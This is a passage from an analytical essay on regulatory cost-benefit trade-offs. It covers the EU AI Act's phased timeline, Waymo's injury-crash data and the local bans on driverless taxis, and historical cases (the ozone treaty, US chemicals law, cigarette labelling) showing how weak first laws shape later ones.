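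The numbers don't transfer directly to the AI Act either. Much of the damage to apps came from lost advertising revenue, and the AI Act doesn't restrict how AI companies earn money in that way. Its high-risk rules also cover a minority of AI systems, whereas nearly every app handles personal data. But fixed costs still discourage small experiments under the AI Act, including some that would have turned out well. An estimate based on hours of paperwork leaves out the value of those lost experiments.

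### Where the Act stood in late 2026

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, lending and exams |
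| August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as machines and medical devices |

The last two dates used to be August 2026 and August 2027. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In it, lawmakers admitted that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards are technical instructions, and a company that follows them can presume it has met the law's requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

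Postponing the rules made sense financially, since a company that complies before the standards exist may have to do the work twice. But for 16 months, job and loan applicants go without whatever protection the rules would have provided.

The Omnibus also relaxed some rules. AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer counts as a safety component, and the Commission can waive duties that repeat existing product law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, still calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive and the EU has mostly given itself more time.

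For general-purpose models the Commission relies on a code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the law and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

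Enforcement has barely had time to begin. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, met on 17 September to discuss enforcement priorities and recent incidents. He thinks the agenda looks like that of a regulator with cases to handle, but an agenda is weak evidence that those cases exist.

### Late products and changed habits

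Several well-known AI products reached Europe late, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. Google held back its Bard chatbot in 2023 after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. Meta paused its AI assistant in 2024 over the GDPR, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms when it delayed its AI features that year. These delays are a drawback of European regulation, but repealing the AI Act would not have prevented them.

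Bonefeld-Dahl gives the clearest example against the Act itself. A manufacturer kept losing production at night because animals set off the light barriers that stop its machines when someone comes too close. It developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after looking at the Act's requirements. She doesn't name the company, so nobody can check how much the Act contributed. A camera that mistakes a person for an animal could also leave a dangerous machine running, which is the kind of risk the rules exist to prevent. The Omnibus probably wouldn't exempt the camera. The best outcome would have been a cheap way to prove that it worked, which the missing standards were meant to provide.

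It is harder to tell whether the Act has made general-purpose models safer. Most large developers had safety frameworks before they signed the code, as they did before California's disclosure law. xAI's signature may mean more, since the company signed only the safety chapter. Developers who sign must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the risks of each of their most capable models. The full reports aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they have led any company to test more thoroughly or hold back a model.

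### The broad rules and the frontier duties

The case that the Act is a net loss is strongest for AI inside machines and medical devices. Bonefeld-Dahl argues that these products already face strict safety law and have raised "no red flags". If so, a second set of requirements can't reduce the already low risk by much, while manufacturers pay to comply with both sets and drop some useful projects. The absence of known problems is only moderately reassuring, since AI safety functions are still fairly new. But adding an AI clause to the existing machine or device rules would usually be cheaper than imposing a second set, and Bonefeld-Dahl asks for much the same thing.

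Hiring and lending software is different, because no regulator checks it before it goes on sale. Discrimination law applies, but the Commission points out that people often can't find out why an AI system decided against them, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove. Records and testing could make it easier to prove. The Act also has an advantage over New York City's rules, because it defines its categories mainly by a system's purpose and puts most of the work on the company that sells the system. Supporters can add that without the Act, companies might have faced up to 27 different national laws. The savings from having one law depend on how many countries would have passed their own.

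So the broad rules may fail the test for machines and pass it for hiring tools that screen many people. The most useful evidence after December 2027 would be how often the required checks find a fault that the seller then fixes, how much the rules add to firms' spending, and how many worthwhile projects firms drop because of them. Britain and Switzerland could serve as a rough comparison, although many of their companies will follow the Act to sell in the EU.

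The duties on the most capable models have to prevent much less harm to justify their cost. Suppose 15 developers each spend €10 million a year on them, or €150 million in total. The duties would break even if they cut the yearly probability of a €100 billion disaster by 0.15 percentage points. Delay could cost as much as compliance. If Europeans gain €10 million a day from a new model, holding it back for 15 days costs another €150 million. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release, so developers have little reason to wait once their own tests are done.

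The American state laws now require some of the same work, so the European duties add less cost and less benefit. The EU mainly adds a stronger regulator. The Commission can demand access to a model for testing, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These powers probably make the frontier duties worth their cost, provided the AI Office has the staff and political backing to use them against American companies.

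In the model by Laufer and his co-authors, a weak standard that applies only to finished products backfires. The postponement itself is unlikely to backfire in this way, because until December 2027 the EU has roughly the reverse arrangement. It places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and few on the companies that build high-risk products from them.

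## Driverless cars: when a rule keeps out a safer machine

A safety rule can cause deaths if it keeps people using something more dangerous than the product it restricts. Driverless taxis are an unusually well-measured example. Waymo runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel in 15 US metropolitan areas. On city streets, they have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, so a rule that keeps them off those streets probably causes injuries. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, which the data don't cover.

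### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared three policies on how safe driverless cars must be before the public can use them. One allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The other two allow them only once they are 75% or 90% safer.

The answer depends on more than the cars' safety on the first day. Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) also varies how fast the cars spread, how fast they improve, whether owners can upgrade old ones, and whether people travel more because of them. For each set of assumptions, the model estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

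| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run under every combination of conditions Kalra and Groves tried, and in the short run under nearly all of them.

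Very little of this gain comes from the first cars being slightly safer. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of miles prevent 200 deaths a year. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 30% of miles prevent 10,800. In the early-release scenario, the cars reach that level of safety by 2035 because they improve with the miles they drive, and by then many people already own one. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that releasing imperfect cars produces good ones sooner.

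Experience since 2017 supports part of that assumption. In their first 71 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes that set off an airbag, or 0.48 per million miles. The company's figures imply a rate of about 0.23 over the next 200 million miles. The mix of cities also changed, so learning may not explain the whole improvement.

But Waymo made its cars much safer than human drivers without mass sales, using a fleet of taxis that drove over 4 million miles a week in 2026, less than a hundredth of one percent of all US driving. So the study's case for selling barely safer cars to the public looks weaker than it did in 2017. Keeping out a much safer car looks harder to justify, because each year of delay leads to more avoidable deaths when the car is already good. The cars have also spread far more slowly than in the early-release scenario, so its figure of 1.1 million lives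 saved by 2070 is not a forecast.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company, and said that neither he nor the company had influenced the report.

### Waymo's record on city streets

The main peer-reviewed evidence is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. According to Waymo's summary, its rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92% below the human rate, and its rate of crashes that injured cyclists was 82% below.

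Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same basic method. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. The count includes crashes that were somebody else's fault and injuries to people outside the taxi.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
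| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fell the least of these, perhaps because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

Waymo's own researchers led this work, so the company could have favoured methods that make its cars look safer. Outsiders can check much of it, because the crash counts come from reports required by federal law and Waymo publishes its data. The largest adjustment accounts for human drivers' crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32% of their injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 74%.

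The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. This makes it the right comparison for measuring how Waymo changes road safety overall, but it exaggerates the benefit to someone who would otherwise ride with a sober professional. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with human-driven taxis. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

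Waymo had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, but that figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. With three more Waymo crashes, the reduction would still be 90%.

The RAND study was about deaths, but the data can't yet show how many deaths Waymo prevents. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than US drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. Waymo wasn't to blame, but the death counts in the comparison because the statistics for human drivers include such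 cases too. Waymo therefore needs many more miles for a meaningful comparison. The company's simulations of past fatal crashes suggest that its cars would have avoided most of them, but simulations are weaker evidence than a record on real roads.

### How many injuries a ban causes

If a city keeps driverless taxis out, some of their passengers will go by human-driven car instead, and others will walk, take the bus or stay at home. Taxis also drive empty between passengers. Let *M* be the miles the driverless taxis would have covered, in millions, and *f* the human-driven miles they would have replaced, as a share of *M*. With *h* and *w* for the injury crashes per million miles of human drivers and driverless taxis:

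Extra injury crashes caused by the ban = *M* × (*f* × *h* − *w*)

A negative answer means the ban prevents crashes. The table applies the calculation to 100 million miles. The first four rows use Waymo's crash rate, and the last three use invented rates for a worse machine.

| Driverless taxi | Human rate | Driverless rate | Human miles replaced | Extra injury crashes from a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
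| Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | All | 310 |
| Waymo | 3.77 | 0.67 | Half | 122 |
| Waymo, without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | All | 189 |
| Waymo, without the adjustment for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | Half | 61 |
| 10% safer than people | 3.77 | 3.39 | All | 38 |
| 10% safer than people | 3.77 | 3.39 | Half | −151 |
| 20% more dangerous than people | 3.77 | 4.52 | All | −75 |

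By Waymo's main figures, a ban prevents injuries only if less than 18% of the taxis' miles replace human driving. But if a car is only 10% safer per mile than human drivers and half its miles are additional traffic, allowing it increases total injuries.

At its 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 208 million miles a year. If those miles replaced human driving one for one, they would prevent about 645 injury crashes a year, including about 42 with serious injuries or deaths. That is one serious crash prevented about every nine days, close to Waymo's own estimate of one every eight.

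### Rules to protect drivers' jobs

Minneapolis came close to such a ban. On 1 October 2026 its city council voted to require a person in every driverless vehicle. The rule would have let the cars operate, but paying someone to sit in each one removes much of the reason to run a driverless taxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule because he thought it didn't make sense (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). The council failed to override him on a 7–5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

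Supporters of the proposed Minneapolis restrictions gave two reasons: safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Hughes judged that jobs mattered more (*Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, 2026). Drivers' unions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have also raised both concerns (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

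Lost jobs are a harm and belong in the net effect. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year (an invented figure), 100 million miles provide work for 2,500 people. By the first row of the table, protecting those jobs means 310 more injury crashes a year, or about one for every eight drivers. If each displaced driver would lose $10,000 a year, the rule saves eight drivers $80,000 in total and allows one more injury crash. It would be better to let the taxis in and compensate the drivers, but if a city refuses to compensate them, they have good reason to oppose the taxis.

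The safety argument for requiring a monitor in Minneapolis was stronger than the national figures suggest, because the cities in Waymo's data get little or no snow. Requiring a monitor for the first winter, and dropping the requirement if the cars drove safely, would have addressed that concern and been much less burdensome than a permanent rule.

San Diego's city council called for more safeguards in September after reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). If an ambulance arrives late because a taxi blocked the street, the resulting harm doesn't appear in crash data. But such delays would have to cause about 20 deaths or serious injuries per 100 million miles to cancel Waymo's benefit, and nobody has reported anything near that. Local transport officials are still asking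 for more control over the cars, most recently after an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the company's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there were no collisions.

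Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. It stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By late July it was returning to freeways (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The DMV had also imposed earlier restrictions after the May incidents (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

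Waymo can't answer the DMV with its 82% figure, because the company excludes freeways from the comparison for lack of miles driven there. The figure also covers only crashes, so it leaves out cars that enter a work zone and come close to workers without hitting anything.

A short ban probably causes few extra injuries. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, Waymo would cut that by 82% as it does on city streets, and the ban shifts a million miles a month from Waymo to human drivers. A three-month ban would then lead to about 2.5 more injury crashes, and a single car driving into a road crew could injure that many people. Waymo can still drive on city streets, and it can test on freeways with a trained person behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo proves that it has fixed the problem, but has set no timeline. The ban becomes harder to justify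 the longer it lasts after a working fix exists.

### The Cruise crash of 2023

Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. The risk of a backlash can change the result of the RAND comparison. Suppose a backlash after early release would delay the cars so long that they save only 300,000 lives by 2070 instead of 1.1 million. Waiting until 2040, which saves 580,000, is then better if the chance of such a backlash is above 65%.

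The nearest thing to a test came on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video with the dragging, a claim Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

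The backlash ruined Cruise but didn't stop the industry. Waymo kept its permits, and California allowed it to expand into Los Angeles five months after the crash. Each company needs its own permit, so the state could act against Cruise, which it distrusted, without restricting Waymo. Federal regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

### Why permits and crash reports helped

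Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's cars are safe. In 2018 a test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona even with a backup driver on board. A newcomer's first cars could easily be less safe than the average human driver, and Kalra and Groves knew of no accepted way to test this before the cars were in wide use.

California deals with this by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. Even a small trial can expose a dangerous car. Over 2 million miles, human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes, a car like Waymo's would have one or two, and a car twice as dangerous as people would have about 15. The dangerous car would cause 7 or 8 more injury crashes than human drivers during the trial, compared with 377 more if it drove 100 million miles before anyone checked.

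A 2021 federal order also requires companies to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag goes off, as well as many minor ones. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires almost no reports of an AI model's failures unless somebody gets hurt. Without the federal order, the public would have to rely on whatever crashes Waymo chose to disclose. The crash reports are a large gain under I (information gained) in the net-effect formula, and they were possible because the rules let the cars onto the road. A city that bans the taxis has to rely on data from other cities, such as Phoenix or San Francisco.

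### Why this sum is easier than one about catastrophes

Injury crashes are common, so a few years of driving are enough to measure how much safer a machine is. Human drivers provide a good baseline because they drive billions of miles in the same cities. Most of the harms and benefits of a ban are injuries caused or prevented, so there is little need to argue about how many dollars a life is worth.

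The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to measure than the risk from driverless taxis. Even 300 years of counting disasters would not reliably distinguish a 1% yearly chance from a 0.5% one. Waymo's lack of figures on deaths is a mild version of the same problem. Regulators also can't try out a catastrophic risk in one city first, whereas a bad taxi does limited harm and the state can take it off the road the next day. The comparison with driverless cars therefore works best for AI products whose failures are frequent and small, though people sometimes use it to warn about the harm of delaying AI as a whole.

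Even with cars, past miles don't measure every risk. Thousands of taxis run the same software, so one faulty update could make all of them dangerous at once. The average over 271 million miles gives little idea of how likely such an update is.

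## Whether weak first laws lead to stronger ones: ozone, chemicals and cigarettes

A weak law's effect on later laws can take decades to appear, whereas a few years of crash reports are enough to judge a rule about taxis. AI laws are too new to show this effect, and California's proposals to strengthen its disclosure law may still fail. Three rules have a longer record: the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, the US chemicals law of 1976 and the US cigarette labelling law of 1965.

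Even a short delay to a strong law can cost more than a weak law is worth. In a hypothetical example, a weak law is worth $20 million a year, and the strong law that would replace it is worth $200 million a year. Without the weak law, the legislature would pass the strong one in five years. The weak law provides $100 million in benefits over those five years, but each year it delays the strong law costs $180 million, so a delay of about seven months cancels the benefit. If the strong law were 40 years away without the weak one, the weak law could delay it by more than four years and still produce a net benefit.

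### The ozone treaty

CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) were once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The original treaty text, in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze CFC use at its 1986 level from 1989, then required cuts of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could wait ten years longer to comply.

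These cuts were too small because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Suppose, in round numbers, that the air holds 3 parts per billion of chlorine, natural processes remove 1% of it a year, and emissions add 0.12 parts per billion a year. If emissions are halved to 0.06, they still add twice the 0.03 that is removed, so chlorine keeps rising toward 6. Just holding it at 3 would take a 75% cut.

The treaty required governments to review its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from expert panels. The first panels finished early. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Synthesis Report* (1989) warned that atmospheric chlorine would at least double over the next century even if every country complied. The models behind the treaty had left out the chemical reactions on polar clouds that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. The panels also found that industry could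 cut CFC use by at least 95% by 2000.

Governments acted on the review within months. They agreed in London in June 1990 to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. According to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, by the US atmospheric agency NOAA, the Copenhagen changes were the first projected to lower chlorine levels in the atmosphere.

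*Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence* (Slaper and colleagues, 1996) projects how each version of the treaty would affect skin cancer rates. Our World in Data's *Excess skin cancer cases per million (Montreal Protocol)* (2026) lists the paper's assumptions and notes that the projections are for fair-skinned people in the United States and north-west Europe.

| Scenario | Assumption | Skin cancer rate |
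| --- | --- | --- |
| No treaty | Emissions grow by 3% a year | Up to four times as high by 2100 |
| 1987 treaty | Five substances fall by 50% by the end of 1999 | Up to twice as high by 2100 |
| Copenhagen version | Production of 21 substances stops by the end of 1995 | Peaks almost 10% higher around 2060 |

On these figures, the 1987 treaty would have been well worth having even if nobody had amended it. If 1,000 people per million initially got skin cancer each year, the rate in 2100 would be up to 4,000 without a treaty and up to 2,000 with the original one. But the rate would still have been rising in 2100, so the original treaty would have postponed much of the harm rather than prevented it.

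The no-treaty scenario probably makes the treaty look better than it was, because it assumes that for over a century no country would have acted on its own. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before the treaty existed. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each acting in its own interest. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, replied that most of the emission data behind this finding were estimates, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported. Even if Sandler and Murdoch are right about the 1980s, their result doesn't show that countries would have ended CFC use on their own in the 1990s.

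#### Why the ozone treaty was easy to tighten

A two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least half of the world's consumption, could change the limits on substances the treaty already covered. The change bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after official notice. The London limits took effect in March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Adding new substances was slower, because such amendments bound only the countries that ratified them.

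The 50% cut would also take effect by default. Governments that wanted to cancel it needed two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of world consumption, whereas in most reforms the people who want a stricter rule have to assemble the majority. The treaty also let any country go further on its own, and it banned imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

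The first cuts may also have made later ones cheaper. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tracked 14 chemicals that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. After 1987, US patents mentioning them rose by about 400% compared with a control group of industrial chemicals, or by 135% under a second method. The rise was gradual, which is evidence against the argument, made by Sunstein and others, that substitutes were ready before the negotiations. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed.

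This is good evidence that the treaty stimulated research, but we can't attribute the whole rise in patents to its weak first version. The rise became statistically significant only in 1989. By then scientists had blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, and within a year governments had agreed to end CFC use. Companies may have been preparing for that ban rather than for the 50% cut already required. Dugoua found a similar rise for chemicals that consumers never see, which makes consumer pressure an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out the expectation of a ban.

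The treaty is easy to amend, but it still doesn't control leaks of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these leaks and space debris could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. The next full scientific assessment is due at the end of 2026.

### The chemicals law that stayed weak for 40 years

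The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". But about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without new tests. To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to prove the risk, weigh it against the costs, and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would deal with it. If a company sued, the agency needed "substantial evidence" for its findings, a stricter test than courts apply to most regulations.

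Getting that evidence was hard too. The EPA could order a company to test a chemical only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, or that companies made a lot of it and people were widely exposed. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. The EPA had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals, and Congress had ordered one of those restrictions in the Act.

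In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. Nobody seriously doubted that asbestos causes cancer, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges objected that the EPA had compared its ban with doing nothing, without showing that milder measures would fail. They also found that the agency had neglected the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might stop a car less reliably. They calculated that banning some products would cost $200–300 million and save about seven lives.

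That is more than three times the standard $9 million per life, so the court was probably right about those products. But the EPA expected most of the lives saved to come from banning asbestos brakes. The agency didn't issue a narrower ban on the brakes, and it banned no other existing chemical under this power before Congress changed the law.

Some lawyers blame the judges, who they think demanded more analysis than Congress had intended. Others blame the words "least burdensome", which let any company propose a milder alternative that the EPA had overlooked. The agency also gave up easily. Weak enforcement can make a poor statute look worse than it is, as it did with New York City's hiring law.

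Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016. The new version dropped the "least burdensome" test and required the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, though the agency still considers cost when choosing a restriction. The EPA can now order tests directly and has deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market. In March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that US companies still imported.

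Chemical companies supported the reform partly because several states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves. The 1976 Act had left states mostly free to do this until the EPA acted, and that freedom helped to strengthen a weak federal law. In exchange for accepting a stronger EPA, companies got a broader bar on new state restrictions.

It is harder to say whether the 1976 Act delayed a better one. Once it passed, opponents of reform could easily answer that an agency was already responsible for dangerous chemicals. But Congress had argued about chemicals for five years before passing the Act, and might otherwise have passed nothing for a long time. The Act also made a real gain by requiring the EPA to phase out PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

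### The cigarette warning that replaced a stronger one

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a rule requiring cigarette packets and advertisements to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Tobacco companies turned to Congress. In 1965 a doctor testified that legislators should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", an argument that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares with recent calls to delay AI rules.

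Congress passed a milder requirement, the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. From 1966 each packet had to carry the warning "Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The warning did not mention death or cancer, and advertisements needed no warning. States and federal agencies could not require any other health warning on packets, and until July 1969 they could not require any in advertisements for cigarettes whose packets carried the label.

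The Act's label was a small improvement on no warning, but the alternative was the FTC's rule, which was stronger and covered advertising. The companies disputed the FTC's authority to issue that rule, so a court might have struck it down. Suppose, for illustration, that the FTC's warnings would have done five times as much good as the label. Then the Act made things worse in expectation if the FTC's rule had more than a 20% chance of surviving, even before counting the Act's bar on state action.

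The Act's expiry date proved valuable. As July 1969 approached, federal agencies proposed requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements and banning broadcast advertisements. Congress responded with a second law, which President Nixon signed in 1970. It ended cigarette advertising on television and radio in January 1971 and put a firmer warning on packets. It also barred states from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons, this time with no expiry date.

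The ban on broadcast cigarette advertisements also ended most of the anti-smoking messages that stations carrying the advertisements had been required to air since 1967. The economist James Hamilton, in *The Demand for Cigarettes* (1972), estimated that the messages had reduced smoking by more than the advertisements had increased it. If he was right, the stronger law did less for health than it seemed to.

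#### The effect on lawsuits

The warning label helped cigarette companies when smokers sued. They could tell a jury that the smoker had read the warning and accepted the risk. They could also argue that federal law barred states from imposing their own labelling rules, and that a state court would be doing so if it held them liable for inadequate warnings. Starting in 1986, several federal appeals courts agreed with the second argument.

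The Supreme Court partly reversed this in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). It held that the 1965 Act did not block claims for damages, but that the later law blocked claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. Smokers could still sue for fraud or broken promises. Three justices would have let all the claims go ahead, and two would have blocked more of them. Congress had barred state "requirements" without saying whether a jury's verdict counted as one, and the courts took 27 years to resolve the question.

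The bar on state rules lasted even longer. In 2001 the Supreme Court used it to strike down Massachusetts rules against outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds. Congress loosened it only in 2009, in the law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco.

Historians mostly treat the 1965 Act as a victory for the companies. The journalist Elizabeth Drew took that view in *The Quiet Victory of the Cigarette Lobby* (1965), and the historian Allan Brandt, who had access to internal industry documents, agreed in *The Cigarette Century* (2007). Their case is strong, because the companies escaped the FTC's rule and got protection from state regulation. There is still dispute over how much protection from lawsuits Congress intended and how much the label itself taught smokers. The Surgeon General's report had already been front-page news, so the label's effect can't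 be cleanly separated from the report's.

### The clauses that made the difference

| Clause | Ozone treaty, 1987 | Chemicals law, 1976 | Cigarette law, 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review or expiry date | A review at least every four years | No deadline for reviewing existing chemicals | The bar on warnings in advertisements expired in 1969 |
| Power to tighten | A two-thirds vote binds everyone | The EPA could act on one chemical at a time | Only Congress could change the label |
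| Burden of proof | On governments that wanted to cancel the 50% cut | On the EPA | Irrelevant, since agencies could not act whatever the evidence |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Mostly allowed until the EPA acted | No other warnings allowed |
| Lawsuits | Not affected | Mostly not affected | The label gave companies a defence |
| Time until a much stronger law | 3 years | 40 years | 5 years for broadcasting, 44 for general powers over tobacco |

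Preemption did the most lasting damage in these cases because it stopped other governments from making up for a weak law. The chemicals law was at least as weak, but it left states room to act, and their rules eventually gave companies a reason to accept reform. If an AI bill has to include preemption, these cases favour a narrow version with an expiry date.

A review clause does little unless somebody can act on the findings. The ozone panels reported to governments that could tighten the limits by vote. The yearly review of California's AI definitions changes nothing unless the legislature acts. The federal FRONTIER Act would let officials loosen its compute threshold but not tighten it.

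The industries also differed, so better clauses would not have fixed everything. Companies that sold CFCs could hope to sell the substitutes, and the large producers had the laboratories to develop them, but cigarette companies had no safe cigarette to sell. The strength of an industry can therefore explain both a law's clauses and its later history. If a cigarette law had copied the ozone treaty's wording, Congress might not have passed it.

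### Do small steps make larger ones likelier?

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their lawns. Only 17% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. This became known as the foot-in-the-door effect.

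Later experiments found much weaker effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), a review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies it covered found no effect or one in the opposite direction. Even a large effect would be weak evidence about legislation, because the experiments tested whether a person who had agreed to one favour would soon agree to another. A legislature's members change over time, and an industry that loses one vote may fight harder in the next.

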